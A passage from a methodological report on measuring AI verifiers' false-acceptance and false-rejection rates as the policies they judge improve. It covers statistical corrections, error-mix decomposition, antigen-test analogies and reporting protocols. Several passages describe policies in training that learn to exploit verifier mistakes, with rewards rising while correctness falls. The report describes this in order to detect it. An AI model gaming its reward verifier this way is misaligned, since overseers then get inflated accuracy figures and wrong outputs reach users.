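A later version, PPI++, avoids this by weighting the verdicts by how informative they are. The table shows the largest share of labels PPI++ can save, calculated from the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

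| Policy error rate | FAR | FRR | Labels saved by PPI++, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 64% |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 2% | 60% | 10% | 2% |

Most of the loss comes from the rarity of errors, and nearly all the rest comes from the higher FAR. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such studies. They reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the predictions carry no information. For the last row, an evaluator may as well use the ordinary formulas.

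### What has to carry over from the labeled outputs

Each method uses labeled outputs to correct verdicts on unlabeled ones, so something must be the same in both sets.

| Method | What must be the same |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, as Lee and colleagues use it | The FAR and the FRR |
| Plain PPI | The average gap between verdicts and correctness |
| PPI++ and related estimators, as Chen and colleagues analyze them | Everything, because the labeled outputs are a random part of the set under evaluation |

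Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the policy's error rate changes. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI gives more precise estimates in large samples, but only when the labels are drawn at random from the same outputs. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on where the labels come from.

Suppose the labels come from a balanced set of an older policy's outputs. With a FAR and an FRR of 10%, the verifier accepts half of that set, the same as the share that is correct, so plain PPI makes no correction. It would then estimate the current policy's error rate at 10.6%, while Rogan–Gladen would estimate 0.75%. The true rate is 2%. With random labels from the current policy, either method would give the right answer on average, at least in large samples. PPI++ doesn't solve the problem, because Fiedler proves that if it uses labels from another model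 and its weight is chosen to keep it unbiased, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Fiedler recommends comparing 1 − FAR − FRR between models before sharing labels, but finding no clear difference doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models' values didn't clearly differ, and their true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. Rogan–Gladen with shared rates still estimated that one model was 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ with labels from both models estimated a gap of one point or less. On the biology questions, where the judges were poor, even PPI++ estimated a 4.8-point lead at 13 to 15 points.

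Outdated rates are especially risky when a team must show that a policy's error rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert such a limit into a limit on the share of outputs the verifier rejects. For an error limit of 3%, a FAR of 10% and an FRR of 10%, the rejection limit is 12.4%. If the FAR has risen to 60%, a policy that errs 5% of the time has only 11.5% of its outputs rejected, so it would appear to pass. They avoid this by measuring both rates on a random sample from the policy being tested and making the rejection limit stricter to allow for uncertainty in those rates. In their simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, this uncertainty made the test noticeably weaker than if the rates were known exactly.

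*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests each new policy directly, because a correction can fail even on identical prompts if the new policy writes in a style that the judge favors. The test compares the true quality of a sample of the new policy's responses with the quality predicted from the judge's scores. If the average difference isn't zero, the evaluator must recalibrate or give up claims about the policy's absolute quality.

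That test protects an estimate of average quality, but it could easily miss a change in the FAR. Suppose an evaluator calibrates a yes-or-no verifier on a policy with a 2% error rate and a FAR of 10%, and the next policy has the same error rate but a FAR of 60%. The average difference is only 0.15 percentage points, while the margin of error with 1,000 labels is about 0.9 points, so the new policy would almost certainly pass.

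## Designing an evaluation for a model that keeps improving

When a verifier's FAR rises, the verifier may have changed, or the policy may be making different errors. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator needs both a fixed test set and fresh samples from each new policy. Errors from other sources can cover some of the cases that these two miss.

| Part of the design | Fault it repairs | Main cost | What it misses |
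|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of errors, sorted by kind and subtlety | A single FAR hides differences between kinds, and nobody notices when the verifier changes | Expert labels, but only once | How common each kind is now; new kinds |
| Fresh random sample from each new policy | Stored errors describe an old policy | Expert labels every time, and more per error as errors become rarer | Rare kinds of error |
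| Errors from stronger policies | The team has no warning before its own policy improves | Expert labels and access to a stronger model | Differences between developers' models |
| Planted errors matched to natural ones | Some kinds have too few natural examples | Building the errors and checking the match | Kinds nobody thought of planting |
| Independent probing for accepted errors | A random sample seldom contains rare weaknesses that training could amplify | Skilled searchers, again after each repair | How often the errors occur in use |

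### Where the errors come from

Evaluations of COVID-19 antigen tests show how a fixed set can work. The tests detect a viral protein, so they find heavy infections more easily than light ones. Denzler, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid comparative evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care antigen tests*, prepared reference samples with high, medium and low viral loads to compare products directly and quickly identify the poor ones. Sensitivity can differ greatly between such bands. In *Clinical performance evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen testing*, one test detected all 8 samples with the most virus, 20 of 26 in the next band, 12 of 31 in the one below and 3 of 34 with the least. Its overall sensitivity in these samples was 43%, which is little guide to its sensitivity in any one band.

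*Multicenter Technical Validation of 30 Rapid Antigen Tests* sets a separate pass mark for each of three overlapping groups of samples. A test should detect 95% of the samples with the most virus, 90% of a group that adds somewhat weaker samples, and 80% of a group that adds weaker ones still. One product detected 97%, 92% and 66%. Those percentages and their confidence intervals fit 35 of 38 samples detected in the middle group and 35 of 53 in the widest, so the product apparently missed all 15 of the weakest samples. Separate groups that didn't overlap would have made this obvious. A team could require a verifier to reject 95% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones, so that good results on obvious errors can't make up for poor results on subtle ones.

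Only a fresh sample of the current policy's outputs shows how common each kind of error is and whether errors of the same kind have become harder to catch. This sample needs more labels than any other part of the evaluation when errors are rare, although sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately saves some.

A team can forecast the errors its verifier may face later by collecting the errors that stronger models make on the same problems. The forecast may be wrong because the team's policy may improve in a different way, and a team that already has the strongest model can't make one. In an exploratory test, Zhang had three language models read wrong programs that had passed their tests. All three did well on programs from a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Two frontier models scored 0.59 to 0.64, slightly above chance, on wrong programs of the kind they write themselves. GPT-5.6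 did better, but still far worse than any reader had done on the small policy's programs. Zhang presents this as a reason for further work, not as a result.

Planted errors are useful for testing the verifier on kinds of error that rarely appear in a fresh sample. The evaluator can check how realistic they are by comparing planted and natural errors of more common kinds. If the verifier accepts 70% of natural unjustified steps in proofs but only 40% of planted ones, the planted errors are too easy to catch, and results for rarer kinds planted the same way are probably too optimistic.

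In independent probing, people or programs that had no part in building the verifier search for wrong outputs that it accepts. They find weaknesses but can't estimate a FAR, because they don't sample outputs at random. They also need a separate source of truth, because the verifier's verdicts can't show which accepted outputs are wrong. In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audit labels reversed the trend. One round of probing isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained judges to resist the weaknesses found in one search. A new search still found inputs that the judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

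### Explaining a change in the FAR

Demographers have a similar problem when they compare death rates in a young and an old population. They solve it by standardization, which applies each population's death rate at each age to the same age distribution. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa extended this method to split the difference between two rates into a part that comes from the make-up of the populations and a part that comes from the rates within each group (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*).

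The same method works for a FAR, with kinds of error in place of age groups. In the earlier example, the verifier accepted 5% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones, and the share of obvious errors fell from 80% to 20%. Suppose it now accepts 80% of the new policy's subtle errors instead of 70%. Combining each mix of errors with each set of acceptance rates gives four FARs.

| Mix of errors (obvious/subtle) | Share accepted (obvious, subtle) | FAR |
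|---|---|---|
| Old: 80/20 | Old: 5%, 70% | 18% |
| New: 20/80 | Old: 5%, 70% | 57% |
| Old: 80/20 | New: 5%, 80% | 20% |
| New: 20/80 | New: 5%, 80% | 65% |

The FAR rises by 47 percentage points. The new mix alone would have raised it from 18% to 57%, so 39 points come from the mix. The other 8 come from the higher acceptance rate for subtle errors.

This split depends on whether the acceptance rates or the mix changes first. If the rates change first, they account for 2 points and the mix for 45. Kitagawa's two-part method averages the two orders, which gives 42 points for the mix and 5 for the rates. A three-part version gives 39 points for the mix, 2 for the rates and 6 for their combined effect. All of these splits are correct, so an evaluator should choose one in advance and keep to it. Changing the mix first suits a team that wants to know what FAR it should have expected from the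 old acceptance rates.

The fixed set helps explain the 8 points. If the verifier still accepts 70% of the stored subtle errors, it hasn't changed in this respect, and the new policy's subtle errors are harder to catch. If it now accepts 80% of the stored errors, the verifier itself has probably changed. This can happen without the team's knowledge, as when Claude Opus 4.7, under the same name, flagged twice as many genuine citations in September as in May.

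Standardization also makes published figures easier to compare. *Estimating Antigen Test Sensitivity via Target Distribution Balancing* (Bosch, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) collects results for four antigen tests that different people had used at home. One test had a sensitivity of 84% and another 65%, but the first had more samples with high viral loads. The paper models each test's chance of detection as a function of viral load, then averages it over the same distribution of loads, which shrinks the gap from 19 points to 5. Changing that distribution shifted sensitivity by over 8 points, more than changing the test did. All four tests passed the 80% mark with one distribution and failed it with another. A standardized FAR is therefore useful for comparing verifiers, but it describes performance in use only if the standard mix of errors matches the current policy's.

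Small samples make the split unreliable. If the fresh sample contains 80 subtle errors and the verifier accepts 64 (80%), the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 70% to 88%, so the apparent rise from 70% could easily be due to chance. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* shows how such a result can reverse. Between 2015 and 2025, changes in the mix of birthweights at a hospital in Kazakhstan appeared to raise mortality by 0.45 per 1,000. When the researchers pooled several years at each end, the changes in mix appeared to lower it by 0.91 per 1,000. They also withdrew an earlier claim that changes within weight groups explained about 95% of the improvement, a figure that ignored the opposite signs of the two parts.

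Even a precise split doesn't identify a cause. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* notes this limit of the same method. Subtle errors could make up a larger share because the policy became more skilled, or because training rewarded errors that the verifier accepts.

### Who sorts the errors

If "subtle" means "missed by the verifier", the FAR for subtle errors is 100% by definition and the split explains nothing. The people who sort errors should therefore use written criteria and not know the verifier's verdicts. The criteria could include whether the error contradicts something else in the output and how long an expert took to find it. Sorting old and new errors together in random order prevents a gradual change in standards from looking like a change in the policy. A second person should independently sort some of the errors.

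Other tests can help measure how subtle errors are. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (Kendall, Denkinger et al., 2025) recommends trying each new test alongside a few cheap, well-understood ones, so that researchers can relate results from different groups of patients. Similarly, a team could keep several old verifiers unchanged and count how many catch each error. This takes little effort, but it can't distinguish between errors that all of them miss.

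To calculate a FAR for each kind of error, someone must sort the errors that the verifier rejected as well as those it accepted. In the classification by Kong and colleagues, unjustified leaps account for 46% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted and 40% of those that another verifier, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted. These percentages don't show whether leaps are especially hard to catch or just the most common flaw in the set.

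A kind of error can also be too broad. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested answer checkers on numbers that differed from the right answer by one. One checker accepted 16.0% of them (95% interval 14.1% to 18.1%). It allowed an error of 0.01%, so it rejected all of these answers when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. A policy working on problems with larger answers could therefore face a FAR of 100% for this kind of error. Correct outputs need sorting by kind too. Differences in spaces and punctuation caused 93% of another checker's failures to recognize equivalent answers. For example, it would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a period.

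No list of error kinds will be complete, so the list needs an "other" category with its own FAR. If this category grows, the evaluator should add new kinds and re-sort the old errors, because otherwise the new definitions would look like a change in the mix. Software can help find groups that nobody listed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that searches for subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen sharply. Experts decide beforehand how large the subgroup and the fall must be to matter. For verifiers, the method still requires labeled errors, so it can't find a kind of error that the graders also miss.

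Standardization needs an acceptance rate under both policies for each kind of error, but there is no old rate for a kind that the old policy never made. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares a model's performance in two settings over a common distribution of cases, and attributes the rest of the change to differences in the cases themselves. An evaluator could similarly compare acceptance rates only for the kinds of error that both policies make, and report new kinds separately.

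### What to report

Suppose the fresh sample in the example contains 5,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A report could begin with these figures.

| Outputs | Number | Accepted | Error rate of the verifier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20 | 1 | FAR 5% (0–25%) |
| Subtle errors | 80 | 64 | FAR 80% (70–88%) |
| All errors | 100 | 65 | FAR 65% (55–74%) |
| Correct outputs | 4,900 | 4,410 | FRR 10% (9–11%) |

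The report should also state the names and versions of the policy and verifier, the verifier's prompt and threshold, the dates of sampling and testing, and the reference standard. It should then calculate the expected results at the policy's error rate in use. Here, the policy errs 2% of the time, so out of 10,000 outputs the verifier would accept 130 of 200 errors and reject 980 correct outputs. About 1.5% of accepted outputs would be wrong, compared with 0.4% if calculated from the old FAR of 18%.

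Kendall and colleagues explain why a test's sensitivity depends so much on the population tested. They estimate that a hypothetical tuberculosis test would detect 33% of cases in the general population, 55% among people with a cough and 68% among people who seek care for symptoms. They recommend publishing results by severity and patient-level data so that others can reweight the results. A developer that can't release its policy's outputs could still publish the share of errors of each kind and the FAR for each, which are all Kitagawa's method requires.

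In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol for training on verdicts. Researchers would report the FAR and FRR on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, or 1 − FAR − FRR with an interval. The protocol also covers the verifier's version and settings, the structure of its errors, probing of model-based verifiers, audits of reference labels, and a trusted reward reported alongside the training reward.

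This would be much better than a single score from a stored set, but the protocol has gaps. Readers can't recover the two rates from the combined figure. Measurements at the start and end can't show when the FAR rose, and in Egashira and colleagues' experiment it reached nearly 100% within about 50 steps. The protocol includes breakdowns of the policy's results by category, but doesn't explicitly include the verifier's error rates by kind of error or expected results at the error rate in use.

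Wan and colleagues fill some of these gaps with nine proposed measures for verifiers of robot policies. They ask researchers to report how often human annotators agree. They also want outputs from the start and end of training to be labeled by the same method, so that a change in grading isn't mistaken for a change in the verifier.

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe the verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. Their survey covers research papers, so it doesn't show whether developers' model cards give more detail.

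### Matching the figure to the use

| Use of the verdicts | Figures that matter most | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Wrong share among accepted outputs, and correct outputs lost | Fresh sample |
| Reward in training | FAR and FRR at several stages, and errors the policy could learn to repeat | Fresh samples during training, and probing |
| Estimating a policy's accuracy | FAR and especially FRR for that policy | Random labeled outputs from that policy |
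| Choosing between verifiers | FAR and FRR by kind, on the same outputs | Fixed set |

The right way to score a filter also depends on what happens to the cases it flags. If a second test must confirm every positive result, cases that the second test would miss don't count against the first. Kendall and colleagues' hypothetical test detects 68% of all tuberculosis cases among people seeking care, but 80% of those that the usual confirmatory test would find. Likewise, if experts check everything a verifier flags, the useful figure is the share it flags of the errors those experts would recognize. Errors that neither would catch still reach users, so the report should also include the overall FAR.

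A verifier with high average accuracy can still be an unreliable reward. Wan and colleagues point out that a policy in training can learn to exploit the few cases where the verifier is wrong, whereas occasional mistakes average out when the verifier selects from a fixed collection. They suggest scoring the first and last versions of the policy with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers not used in training. If the training verifier's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, the panel confirms only a quarter of the gain. The panel may share some of the training verifier's mistakes, so even a confirmed gain needs some human checking.

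### Keeping balanced sets for ranking and development

Balanced sets are still the most efficient way to compare verifiers during development. They give reasonably precise estimates of both error rates from a few hundred labels, and they reveal verifiers that reject everything. In one batch that Yin and colleagues examined, about a third of the 222 generated verifiers rejected everything.

Balanced accuracy is also a good criterion for choosing a judge to compare policies, if the judge's FAR and FRR are the same for every policy. The difference in acceptance rates between two policies then equals their true difference in accuracy multiplied by 1 − FAR − FRR, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges that each ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the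 models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. Adding labeled examples beyond 1,000 to 2,000 hardly helped.

In the simulation, each judge had the same error rates on all five models. That assumption is reasonable for similar versions of one policy, but risky for a weak policy and a strong one. A team can therefore use a balanced set to narrow the list of verifiers, then choose among the best few with a fresh sample from the policy the verifiers will judge.

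### When to test again

A verifier needs a new test whenever the policy changes, users begin to ask for different things, the team alters the verifier's prompt or threshold, or the provider updates the model behind it. For most changes to the verifier, the fixed set is a good first check because it needs no new labels, but a new policy requires fresh outputs.

Wan and colleagues point out that training on verdicts keeps changing the policy, so a correction made before a round of training may fail afterward. The team should therefore sample outputs at several points during training, and more often if the reward rises faster than a trusted measure of accuracy.

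Between tests, a team can watch the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, which requires no labeling. A sudden change is a good reason to test again, but a steady share is weak evidence that the verifier is still accurate. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the FRR is 10%, a rise in the FAR from 10% to 60% increases the share accepted by only one percentage point, and a small improvement in the policy could have the same effect. Experts therefore need to keep labeling a small random sample of accepted outputs even when nothing seems wrong.

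The team should also decide in advance which results would make it stop using the verifier. In the reporting example, the verifier discards 14 correct outputs for each error it catches. If losing 14 correct outputs is worse than letting one error through, the team is better off not filtering until it has a better verifier.
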